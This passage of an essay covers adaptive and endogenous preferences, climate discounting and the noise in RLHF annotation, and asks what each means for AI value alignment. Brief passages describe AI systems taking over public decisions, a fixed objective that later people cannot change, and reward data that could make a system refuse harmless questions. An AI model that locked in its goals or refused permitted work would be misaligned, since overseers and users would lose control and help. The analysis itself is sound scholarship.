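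Agrawal and Keshri (2014), in *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India*, found 13% more reported illness among older widows than among older widowers in national data from 2004, the reverse of the Singur result. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, tested Sen's general claim that disadvantaged people fail to report illness and found that Indians with no formal education had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting some illness. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, found a similar result in data from 2014, although Kerala still reported far more illness than Bihar when they compared states.

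These findings count against the idea that deprivation generally keeps people quiet, but they don't rule out that it keeps some people quiet. Suppose that 40 of every 100 poor villagers are ill and half of those say so, while 15 of every 100 richer villagers are ill and all of them say so. The poor then report more illness, 20 cases against 15, even though half of their illness goes unreported. A better test compares what people say with some independent sign of their condition. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) did this with objective indicators of disability and ill health, and found that the region where older women lived generally had a significant effect on how they perceived their health.

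The Singur survey is suggestive at best, and it concerns beliefs about health rather than preferences. Doubts about what people say they want are harder to settle, because nobody can check whether a widow wants no more than she has in the way a doctor can check whether she is well.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences. A person wants something out of reach, finds the frustration unpleasant, and stops wanting it without deciding to. Elster distinguished this from deliberate self-discipline, as when a Stoic trains himself to want less, and from learning. Someone who has lived in both a village and a city and settled on the village will not change her mind merely because she could move again, but the fox probably would change his if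 he could reach the grapes.

Elster criticized the utilitarian practice of judging a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. If ten people want grapes and only two can get them, eight are frustrated. A government could build a higher fence that kept everyone out, wait until all ten had decided that grapes were sour, and then record no frustration, even though two people had lost their grapes and nobody had gained any.

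Sen argued that people who are used to inequality may take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems feasible, which is a sensible way to avoid constant disappointment. Their deprivation then hardly appears in measures of happiness or desire, even though they are still underfed and overworked. Sen proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can avoid preventable illness, read, or appear in public without shame. He also calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if it had had Africa's ratio of women to men, a loss that satisfaction surveys could not have recorded because they only cover living people.

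The philosopher Martha Nussbaum took the argument further in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described Vasanti, a woman in Ahmedabad who stayed for years with a violent husband and seems to have thought of the abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum concluded that governments should secure a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and safety from violence, whether or not people ask for them. Clark (2009), in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, warned that adaptation has serious implications for the capability approach too. If its defenders choose the capabilities by asking poor people what matters to them, the list can reflect those people's low expectations. If they don't ask, they need some other authority for the list.

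The philosopher Serene Khader objected in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) to describing deprived women as people with no real wants of their own. A woman who eats last may know that she is hungry and judge that she needs to keep her in-laws' goodwill. Khader therefore narrowed the definition, counting a preference as inappropriately adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she would probably give it up after reflection and under better conditions. The fox's dislike of grapes would not qualify if he had plenty of other food. An outsider who suspects that a preference qualifies has to discuss it with the person who holds it, and may be wrong.

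### East and West Germans after reunification

Circumstances affect what people want even when they aren't starving. In his 1998 article *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles argued that markets and other economic institutions influence preferences in many ways, including by affecting how people interpret a situation, which norms survive and how parents bring up children. For instance, people whose jobs let them direct their own work tend to value self-direction more outside work too.

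Bowles later emphasized an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at day-care centres in Haifa. Some centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it did not fall back when the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have begun to think of the extra time as something they could buy. They might also just have learned that nothing very bad happened to people who were late, which would be a change of belief. Experiments on behaviour often leave open whether preferences or beliefs have changed.

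The division of Germany provided a much larger test, this time of political preferences. From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist regime with extensive redistribution, while West Germans lived in a market economy. Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, treated the border as an experiment, assuming that its location was unrelated to what people on either side already thought about the state. They compared survey answers after reunification about how far the government, rather than private individuals, should be responsible for people's financial security. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2005), they reasoned that the two populations should not have differed systematically if regimes had no effect on preferences. Any effect could have gone either way, since people might have turned strongly against a system they had been forced to live under.

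East Germans were more in favour of redistribution and state intervention than West Germans. Some of this could have been self-interest, as the East was poorer and stood to gain, but the difference remained after the economists controlled for economic incentives. It was especially large among older people, who had spent more of their lives under communism. Eastern opinion was moving towards Western opinion at a rate that would close the gap in one to two generations. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the study, gives two possible explanations, that schools had taught the virtues of communism or that people had become used to a large public sector.

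The forecast may have been optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that East Germans still favored redistribution more than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that the gap was closing more slowly than before. Some of the difference had passed to people born after reunification.

The division of Germany was not a clean experiment. In 2020 Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann pointed out that the two regions already differed before the war, for example in the size of the working class and in how many women had jobs. About a fifth of East Germans also left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they probably supported the regime less than those who stayed. The stronger effect among older people doesn't fully resolve these problems, because older people also had the most time to absorb whatever was distinctive about the region before 1945. Still, four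 decades of different schools, jobs and newspapers probably explain at least some of the gap.

The study compares two groups with different histories, so it gives no reason to treat the Western answers as what Germans really want and the Eastern answers as preferences distorted by communism. A researcher who had asked people in either country about the welfare state would have received sincere answers, partly shaped by the institutions in question.

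### Preferences that evolution left behind

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider a cause that everyone shares, natural selection. They adapt a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. Your belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have any grounds for it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It shaped many human values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and it had no tendency to favour what is actually good. If so, people hold those values without justification.

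Some versions of the argument challenge every moral value, while others challenge only a few, such as the desire for retribution or the habit of favouring our own species. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the arguments are extremely controversial. The most sweeping version also leaves a developer with no way to proceed. She can't align a system with "the true moral theory" instead, because the argument also casts doubt on her judgement that this is the right target. Some philosophers reply that moral facts depend on human attitudes, much as the rules of etiquette do, in which case evolution can't have led people very far from them. The narrower versions look more plausible, partly because they leave some values unchallenged, which people can use to criticise the rest.

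The pill analogy also fits some preferences better than others. A liking for sweet food, unlike a belief about baobabs, is not a claim that can be false, so learning its evolutionary origin gives nobody a reason to stop eating sweets. The argument applies where a preference rests on a judgement of worth, for example that distant strangers matter less than neighbours or that animals hardly matter at all. A long-run goal would have to take a position on such questions. A critic of the East German regime could point to West Germans for comparison, but there are no humans without an evolutionary history to compare with.

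### Baber's defence of preferences

The philosopher Harriet Baber has defended preference satisfaction against Nussbaum's examples. In her 2007 article *Adaptive Preference*, she argued that most of the women in these cases choose the least bad option they have and do not prefer their conditions. Someone who stays with a violent husband because she has no income and nowhere to go would rather have a safe home, and she is badly off because that preference is unsatisfied. A preferentist, a term Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took from Baber, can therefore explain what is wrong with her life without a list of capabilities. If someone does prefer a plain life after considering the alternatives, Baber sees no reason to think a grander one would be better for her.

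Baber's reply is persuasive about many of the examples, including Khader's woman who eats last. The mistake in those cases was to read a choice between poor options as a preference for poverty. The reply is less persuasive about the fox, who no longer has a wish for grapes that could be frustrated. Baber can deny that such complete adaptation is common, but the preferentist still has to say either that the higher fence did the fox no harm or that his former preferences still count.

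Others worry about who makes the diagnosis. The philosopher Uma Narayan discussed the women of a religious community in Delhi who lived in seclusion and veiled in public. They disliked some of the restrictions but valued the standing these gave them. Narayan complained in 2002 that Western feminists tend to imagine such women as either prisoners or dupes, when they are bargaining like everyone else. Critics of Sen's line of research have gone further and suggested that questions about gender inequality introduce a foreign idea to rural Indian families. Sen replied that people living in an unequal society need not accept its view of women, so the criticism can come from inside it. He also noted, in his earlier paper, that paid work and political organisation can sharply change how women see their position.

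The paternalism worry is serious for AI. A company that wanted to ignore its users could easily dismiss their complaints as the product of bad conditions. It could dismiss their approval the same way, although it would have less reason to.

### When an origin counts against a preference

Most people would keep their taste in music, their loyalty to a football club and their belief in human rights after learning how they came to have them. We therefore need a way to tell origins that discredit a preference from ordinary ones.

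Elster argues that if someone wants to do a thing, and is free both to do it and not to do it, then necessity did not produce the want. This test works well for the fox, but it accepts too many habits that outlast their cause. East Germans were free to want a smaller state after 1990, and many still wanted a larger one. Their preference may always have been sound, or forty-five years may have made it permanent.

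Another test, from the philosopher John Christman, is whether the person would disown the preference if she learned how she came to have it. Dale and Saad's pill-taker would. But an upbringing thorough enough to produce a preference may also lead someone to approve of that upbringing. Khader avoids this problem by considering what the preference is for as well as where it came from, but that requires some view of a good life. People widely agree about hunger and violence, so needing such a view is less of a problem there than for the proper size of the state.

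Bernard Williams proposed what is probably the most useful test of legitimacy in a late essay. He argued that people's acceptance of a power does not help to justify it if the power's own coercion produced that acceptance. The test excludes a preference only as evidence in favour of the arrangement that produced it, so nobody has to decide which preferences are healthy. If a widow has learned from her family to expect little, her low expectations can't help to justify how the family treats her, and Sen adds that her acceptance helps to keep the inequality going. The test gives no reason to discount her views on the village school or the price of rice. Similarly, East Germans' liking for state provision would be poor evidence that the old regime had governed well, but they have as much right as anyone else to vote on pensions.

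This gives doubts about where a preference came from a fairly limited role. They weaken the preference as evidence but don't reduce the standing of the person who has it. The test has gaps. Most influences on people are not coercive, and it isn't obvious how much deliberate persuasion should count as coercion. The same difficulty arises when an AI system itself changes what its users want. Nor can anyone apply the test without knowing where a preference came from.

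### Contentment and resignation in choice data

A developer who learns from people's choices is usually in that position. For example, an assistant might suggest plans to three women in a village. Each can carry on at home (plan H) or apply for a paid job (plan J). Plan H is worth 2 to each of them.

- The contented woman has had such a job and didn't much like it. For her, J is worth 1.
- The constrained woman would love the job, which would be worth 6 to her, but she thinks she has only a one in five chance of getting it. A failed application would mean a family quarrel, worth −0.25. So J has an expected value of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = 1.
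- The resigned woman once wanted the job just as badly. Her family refused so often that she stopped wanting it, and J is now worth 1 to her.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1 means each of them chooses H about 73% of the time. A reward model trained on the choices of any one of them would learn the same gap, and more ratings would only make the estimate more precise.

The assistant can identify the constrained woman by asking a better question: what would each of the three choose if the job were certain? She picks the job about 98% of the time, while the other two still pick it only about 27% of the time. Baber describes this kind of case, and a developer can deal with it by asking about more options, including ones that people don't currently have.

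No such question separates contentment from resignation. The two remaining women now have the same values for every option, so they give the same answers, with the same frequency, to every comparison anyone could devise. In Bayesian terms:

odds of resignation after the data = odds before × P(data if resigned) / P(data if contented)

The two probabilities are equal whatever the data, so the fraction is always 1. A developer who starts out thinking that resignation and contentment are equally likely will still think so after a million ratings. This is a different problem from the one Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that behaviour alone can't show which choices were mistakes. Here the developer knows both women's present preferences perfectly but doesn't know their pasts.

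A developer might be able to tell resignation from contentment by asking people how they came to their views, or by following them as their circumstances change, as the German researchers did. The usual training data contains neither kind of evidence. If the resigned woman had a real offer of work for a year, she might start to want it again. But the contented woman might start to want it too, and it would be hard to say whether either had recovered an old preference or acquired a new one. Even with a full biography, someone would have to decide which histories count against a preference.

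A defender of measured preferences can reply that if the data can't show that a woman is resigned, they also give nobody a reason to overrule her, and that an assistant that kept urging the contented woman to get a job would be insulting and useless. That seems right for most requests. The assistant can help either woman plan a week at home without knowing how she came to want one, and if she changes her mind she can ask for something else.

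A long-run goal removes that safeguard. If a system had learned that women in the village prefer to stay at home, it would have no reason to help create jobs there, so the resigned woman would never get the offer that might have revived her interest. Her daughters would grow up in a village with few jobs for women and might well come to share her preference. Anyone who later measured the daughters' preferences would find that they matched the goal.

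## The discount rate for climate damage

People who will be born in 2100 can't answer a survey now, although governments make decisions every year that will affect them. Climate policy is the best-known example. Most of the cost of cutting emissions falls on people alive today, especially in rich countries, while most of the benefit goes to people in poor countries and people not yet born.

Economists compare costs and benefits at different dates using a discount rate, the percentage by which a sum loses value for each year it lies in the future. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives the example of a 3% rate, at which £103 a year from now is worth £100 today. Many economists take the rate from financial markets, where living people save, lend and borrow for their own reasons. The dispute over climate damage is largely about whether those choices can legitimately set policy for future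 generations, who have not yet made any.

In 2006 the British government published the Stern Review, in which the economist Nicholas Stern and his team called for urgent cuts in emissions and used a discount rate of about 1.4%. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that this conclusion depended on an extreme assumption about discounting. His own work used about 5.5%. For damage of $1 trillion in 100 years, the two rates give:

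- at 1.4%, $1 trillion / 1.014^100 ≈ $249 billion today
- at 5.5%, $1 trillion / 1.055^100 ≈ $4.7 billion today

A government using Stern's discount rate would pay up to $249 billion now to prevent the damage, while one using Nordhaus's would pay less than $5 billion.

### The Ramsey rule

Both sides usually explain their rates with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who worked on the theory of saving in the 1920s:

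r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is the rate of pure time preference, which is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year further in the future it occurs, even if she is no richer than anyone today. With δ at 1.5%, welfare a century from now counts about 23% as much as the same welfare today. Stern's team thought the date alone should make no difference. They set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that something other than climate change wipes out humanity, so welfare a century from now still counts about 90% as much.

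The second term accounts for later people being richer. In it, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, describes a thought experiment for choosing η. A government can move money from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000, but some of it is lost in the transfer. A person who would accept losing up to 60% is committed to an η of 1. By the same formula, an η of 2 means accepting a loss of up to 84%.

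| | δ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |

Accounts of Nordhaus's rate vary. Greaves lists it as 5%, with δ at 1%. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts his long-term rate at 4.5%, which would make the trillion dollars worth about $12 billion. The gap from Stern is very large at any of these rates.

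Only about a third of the gap in the table comes from pure time preference. If Nordhaus had used Stern's δ and kept his other numbers, his rate would have been 4.1%, and the damage would still have been valued at only $18 billion. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how rich later people will be and how much that should matter. Giving less weight to benefits for later people because they will be richer doesn't deny them equal standing, since a rich neighbour today also has a weaker claim to help than a poor one. Growth of 2% a year would make the average person about seven times richer after a century, but the people harmed by climate change may be poorer than average. Greaves points out that a higher η can also favour stronger action on climate, because it gives more weight to victims who are poorer than the people paying.

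### Market behaviour or ethics

The descriptive position is that economists should observe the discount rate in the market. Nordhaus cited returns on investment of around 6%. If money can earn that much elsewhere, spending it on a project that returns 1.4% seems a poor way to help anybody, including people in the future. At 5.5%, $4.7 billion would grow to $1 trillion by the time the damage arrived, so on this view it is hard to justify spending $249 billion to prevent it.

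This is the best argument for the market rate, but it depends on somebody actually investing the $4.7 billion and nobody spending the proceeds for a hundred years. A government that neither cuts emissions nor sets the money aside leaves future generations with the damage and no compensation. Market returns can also be misleading here, because a coal plant may pay its owners 6% but return much less to society once the harm from its smoke is included. Greaves calls it wildly implausible to assume that private and social returns are equal.

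Nordhaus also tried to show that Stern's rate had absurd results. He imagined a quirk of the climate that would cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that Stern's method would justify paying 15% of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. The figure is large because the loss is a fixed share of output and so grows with the economy. If the loss grows at 1.3% a year and economists discount it at 1.4%, its present value shrinks by only about 0.1% a year, so small losses over many centuries add up to a large total. A defender of Stern can reply that nobody should trust a forecast of steady growth for centuries, but the Stern Review's own damage estimates also relied heavily on the distant future.

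The other descriptive argument is that market interest rates can be regarded as a kind of vote, because they reflect how much people are willing to give up now for more later. On this view, an economist who substitutes his own rate overrules the public. Nordhaus accused the Review of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner", and the economist Martin Weitzman accused Stern of paternalism. Defenders of measured preferences make the same complaint about AI developers who would replace people's ratings with a theory of the good.

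The prescriptive position is that choosing a discount rate for public policy is partly an ethical decision, whatever the market does. Its supporters don't need to claim that people are wrong to be impatient. A woman who spends her bonus on a holiday and has a smaller pension at seventy bears the loss herself, but that gives her no authority to impose a similar loss on someone else's granddaughter. Greaves cites Nordhaus himself among those who distinguish discounting within a life from discounting between lives. The market is also a strange kind of vote, because someone with a thousand times another person's savings has far more influence on the interest rate, and people born in 2100 have none.

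Kenneth Arrow, who had co-chaired the NOAA panel, gave a more openly ethical defence of pure time preference. Morality lets people care more for their family and friends than for strangers, so perhaps it also lets a generation care more for itself. Arrow calculated that, on some plausible assumptions, a pure time preference rate (δ) of zero would require people to save more than two thirds of their income. This seems harsher than asking the rich to give to the poor, because the beneficiaries are expected to be richer than the savers. His critics reply that a father can spend money on his daughter that would do more good elsewhere and still think a stranger's pain matters as much as hers. Arrow's argument is persuasive about saving but much less so about emissions, because emissions damage what later generations will live on rather than merely failing to add to it.

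If the government's only job is to act for its present citizens, their pure time preference may still affect policy. The economist Stephen Marglin took it as axiomatic in 1963 that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens. Arthur Pigou, by contrast, had earlier called the state "the trustee for unborn generations". Even Marglin's view doesn't by itself justify using the market rate. He argued in the same article that people might want to save more for the future together than any of them would save alone, and the market rate can't reflect that preference because nobody can act on it alone.

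Stern and his supporters are also living people, and their views about justice have no special authority. Greaves reports the reply that the Review was advice to a democracy, whose citizens could debate and reject it. This recalls Sagoff's distinction between consumers and citizens. Both sides have to rely on the judgement of people alive now, but people who argue about what they owe to later generations are at least considering that question, which they mostly aren't doing when they choose mortgages and pensions.

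### A rate most experts would accept

Drupp and colleagues asked economists who had published on discounting what rate they would recommend for projects lasting more than a century. Of the 627 they contacted, 185 gave figures. The median recommendation was 2%, which would make the trillion-dollar damage worth about $138 billion today. Answers ranged from 0 to 10%, but more than three quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% would be comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%.

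The economists agreed much less about ethics. The most common value for pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5% and the highest was 8%. On average, they thought a government should give 62% of the weight to justice towards future generations and the rest to forecast market returns. Four fifths thought both were relevant. The statistical results imply that an economist who relied only on market returns would recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice.

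A later survey of philosophers, reported in Nesje, Drupp and Freeman's *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), also found strong support for 2%, though the philosophers differed from the economists on how to bring ethics into the evaluation. The survey had only 29 participants, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

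Weitzman showed in 1998 that people who are unsure whether Stern or Nordhaus is right may end up much closer to Stern than to the midpoint between them. If each rate has a 50% chance of being correct, the average present value of the damage is (249 + 4.7) / 2, or about $127 billion. A single rate of 2.1% would give the same value, although the average of the two rates is 3.45%. Over 200 years the equivalent rate falls further, to about 1.75%, because the lower rate accounts for almost all of the average present value. Christian Gollier found that averaging future values instead of present ones gives the opposite result. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, but continuing disagreement about why.

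An official who needs a discount rate has good reason to use 2%. But the surveys don't resolve the objection that experts are imposing their ethics, because they still rely on experts, even if a couple of hundred rather than one. Drupp and colleagues also acknowledge that their selection may under-represent people from developing countries, where much of the damage will occur.

### Jefferson and Madison on binding the next generation

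Political thinkers considered the authority of one generation over another long before economists expressed it as a discount rate. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and take what it produces without owning it, as when a tenant may pick apples from an orchard he can't sell.

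Jefferson considered an extreme case in which two French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled the whole income from French land. He argued that the French would not have to leave their country to the bankers, because they had received their rights to the land from nature, as their ancestors had, and owed nothing. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months. He concluded that no public debt, law or constitution could rightfully last more than 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

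In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a reply dated 4 February 1790, Madison argued that the living inherit improvements made by the dead as well as the earth itself, and take on some obligations in return. He thought a nation may borrow to repel a conquest that would have harmed many later generations, and that the existing American debt had perhaps been incurred mainly for posterity. He proposed that the burdens the dead leave to the living should not exceed the benefits they provided. Nordhaus's point about investment is similar, since people who leave their descendants factories, schools and medicines might claim to have compensated them for some warming. Under Madison's test, they would have to show that these benefits are at least as great as the harm from that warming.

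He also worried that if all laws lapsed together every nineteenth year, property rights would lapse with them, and people would fight over whether to restore them. His solution was that people who live under a law and don't oppose it may count as having tacitly accepted it. Without some assumption like this, he argued, even majority rule would need new consent from everyone who came of age.

Jefferson had anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that a power to repeal old laws is not equivalent to having them expire, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can prevent a majority from using it. He was surely right, and Madison was right that letting all laws expire would be dangerous. But Madison's argument is limited when applied to climate policy, because silence can count as assent only when people have a practical way to object. Later generations can amend a constitution,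 with difficulty, but they can't remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere by repealing a law. Madison wanted Jefferson's principle kept in view as a "salutary curb" on the living, to stop them from placing unjust burdens on their successors.

### Care for descendants and the need to decide

Living people care about their descendants. Some households in the Exxon Valdez survey may have voted for escort ships partly for their grandchildren's sake. A careful study of present preferences could include that concern, so the interests of future people may already be represented.

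Preferences measured today do count future people, in a sense, but only to the extent that living people happen to care about them. If the public loses interest in the year 2150, the people of 2150 count for less, although nothing about them has changed. In 1820 James Mill argued that women did not need the vote because their fathers and husbands already looked after their interests. Some of these men no doubt did, but women were still right to object. We can expect people who care about their descendants to choose well for them sometimes, but caring doesn't give them the right to choose whatever they like.

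The other reply is that somebody has to choose. If a government waits for the consent of people born in 2100, emissions will continue in the meantime, and those people will live with the results. Waiting is therefore also a choice, as Madison saw when he pointed out the harm that lapsing laws could do. This reply is correct, and it refutes any suggestion that people today should do nothing until they have a mandate.

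But the need to decide gives only limited authority. A doctor may set an unconscious stranger's broken leg without asking, but she may not make unrelated decisions about his life, and she has to start asking once he wakes up. Similarly, people now have to choose an emissions policy because every available option will affect later generations, but they do not have to settle every matter that those generations could decide for themselves. Where they can leave a choice open without giving up too much, the argument from necessity favours doing so.

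### Future people and the goals of AI systems

People not yet born cannot rate a model's outputs, so they have no term in Harsanyi's sum unless a designer adds one. In one respect this is harsher than any discount rate in the climate dispute, since even at 5.5%, a trillion dollars of damage a century from now has some present value. Annotators may care about later generations and choose accordingly, but then the system learns only how much the annotators care.

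A developer might answer that a good goal is one future people would approve of when they are alive to judge it. For climate damage, part of that approval is fairly easy to predict, because people in 2100 will need food and dry houses whatever they believe. It is much harder to predict whether they will want a large population or a small one, or machines that make most decisions for them, because those preferences will depend partly on the goals AI systems pursued while they were growing up.

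Suppose a developer is choosing between two goals. Under goal A, AI systems take over most public decisions, and 90% of people in 2100 approve of the arrangement. Under goal B, people keep making those decisions, and 90% of people in 2100 approve of that. Both goals pass the test of whether the people who live with them will accept them. The developer can't use their approval to choose between A and B, because her choice determines whose approval she gets. Standard climate models avoid this problem by giving everyone the same utility function at every date, so people in 2100 consume a different amount from people today but have the same preferences.

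The choice may affect who exists. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies change whom people meet and when they have children, so after a century or two almost nobody alive would have been born under a different policy. Someone living under goal A might owe her existence to it, so her gladness to be alive is poor evidence that A was the right choice.

A forecast would be more useful to the developer if it predicted that people raised under A and people raised under B would both approve of A, because some of A's support would then come from people A had not shaped. Such agreement is most likely on basic matters such as hunger, disease and physical safety. But nobody can poll either group in advance, so the developer would have to predict both groups' views, probably with models trained on data from people alive today.

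Climate policy also differs from AI goals in how much people have to decide now. This year's emissions will warm the planet whether or not anyone has settled the ethics of discounting. An AI system deployed this year needs some instructions, and those will influence later people to some extent, but it doesn't need an objective that later people can't change. A developer who installs such an objective risks locking in the values of a single period, and can't justify this as necessary unless every revisable arrangement would have been worse. Madison's argument from tacit assent wouldn't justify it either, because if the system keeps pursuing its goal whatever people say, their silence isn't evidence of whether they accept it.

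## The ratings that train reward models

Developers can at least question people who are alive today, but those people may not have an answer. Jerry Hausman suspected that Americans who put a price on the Alaskan coast made up their figures during the interview. Annotators who score chatbot replies one after another may also be making up their scores as they go.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for signs of this in two datasets. The 1,500 people recruited for PRISM were English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, and most of them chatted with language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. For PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. In both, the same person often judged similar material more than once. Annotators for most preference datasets never see the same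 thing twice, so nobody can tell whether they would give the same answer again.

The researchers used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings, then counted how often one annotator's scores for a pair differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). In an appendix, they repeat the PRISM count on nearly 44,000 pairs and find 55%, but that figure is probably too high. PRISM participants saw replies from up to four models to their opening message, and the larger count seems to match prompts but not replies. If so, many of its pairs are different replies to the same prompt, which a person would have good reason to score differently.

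### One greeting, three scores

The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which the same annotator gave clearly different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. In one case, a person said hello, and the model said hello back and asked how it could help. The person scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four kinds of response, each of which they think developers should handle differently.

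| Kind of response | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but answers anyway | The greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Discard it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person puts a judgement together while answering | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
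| Measurement artefact: something went wrong with the task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The researchers sorted the cases by their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, and they acknowledge they could not observe what the annotators were thinking. They also started from inconsistent cases, so the 25 non-attitudes out of 44 don't tell us how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Even the greeting's rating may reflect a real preference, since someone who sees an ordinary hello next to a warmer one may mark it down, and the score doesn't record that comparison.

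### Converse on non-attitudes, Slovic on constructed preferences

The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some policies, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, a person's answer in one interview hardly predicted their answer in the next. The link was about as weak over two years as over four, whereas it would have been weaker over four if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and that most of the rest answered more or less at random, perhaps to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant.

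Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions would produce the same instability in people who did have opinions, and when he corrected for this, he found much more stable attitudes. Clearer instructions to annotators would help a good deal if Achen is right, but much less if Converse is right, in which case annotators need a way to say that they have no opinion. Surveys that add a "don't know" option get very different results, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, but a rating scale with no neutral middle doesn't give annotators that option.

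A person with constructed preferences, by contrast, does care about something relevant, but she has no ready-made ranking, so she builds one from whatever the question brings to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic gave the best-known statement of this idea in 1995, but much of the evidence was older. In 1971, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets of roughly equal expected value, one with a high chance of a small win and one with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino.

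A developer could therefore get one ranking by asking annotators to choose between two responses, and the opposite ranking by asking the same people to score each response out of 100. The developer can't determine which ranking to use by collecting more data of either kind.

Wording has a similar effect. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words, and 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The results show that wording affects some annotators' scores, but three pairs are too few to show how much it matters across a whole dataset.

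### Removing the inconsistent annotators

If inconsistent annotators were simply careless, their errors might cancel out. In PluriHarms the errors seem to lean one way. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected if the same number of her scores were picked at random

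A ratio near 1 means an annotator's scores on one topic, such as privacy, vary as much as her scores on all topics. The researchers then split the annotators at the median, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

The researchers report that removing the inconsistent annotators moves mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale and flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Both figures appear to overstate the effect. The 13.2 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the consistent and inconsistent halves, so dropping the inconsistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, and panels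 from the inconsistent half changed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 18.6% looks like the two counts added together (28 out of 150). Removing the inconsistent annotators would then have flipped about 11% of labels, which is still a lot for a step that most developers would regard as routine cleaning.

I worry more about what the ratio measures. Prompts on the same theme vary in harmfulness. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about how an overdose antidote works and 95 to a request for help in drugging someone's drink makes a sensible distinction, but this raises her variance within the theme. Someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions drugs has a lower variance and counts as more consistent. This could explain why the consistent half found more harm. A developer who kept only the consistent annotators might train a system to refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

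Filtering also changes whose judgement counts. It would not exclude any obvious group, since age, sex, politics, religion and a range of psychological traits predicted very little of the inconsistency. But it would make the system stricter about what counts as harm, and the developer would be making that change without asking anyone whether they wanted it. Researchers in the Alaskan survey faced a similar choice about whether to count people who refused to pay on principle. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

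### Where ratings work well

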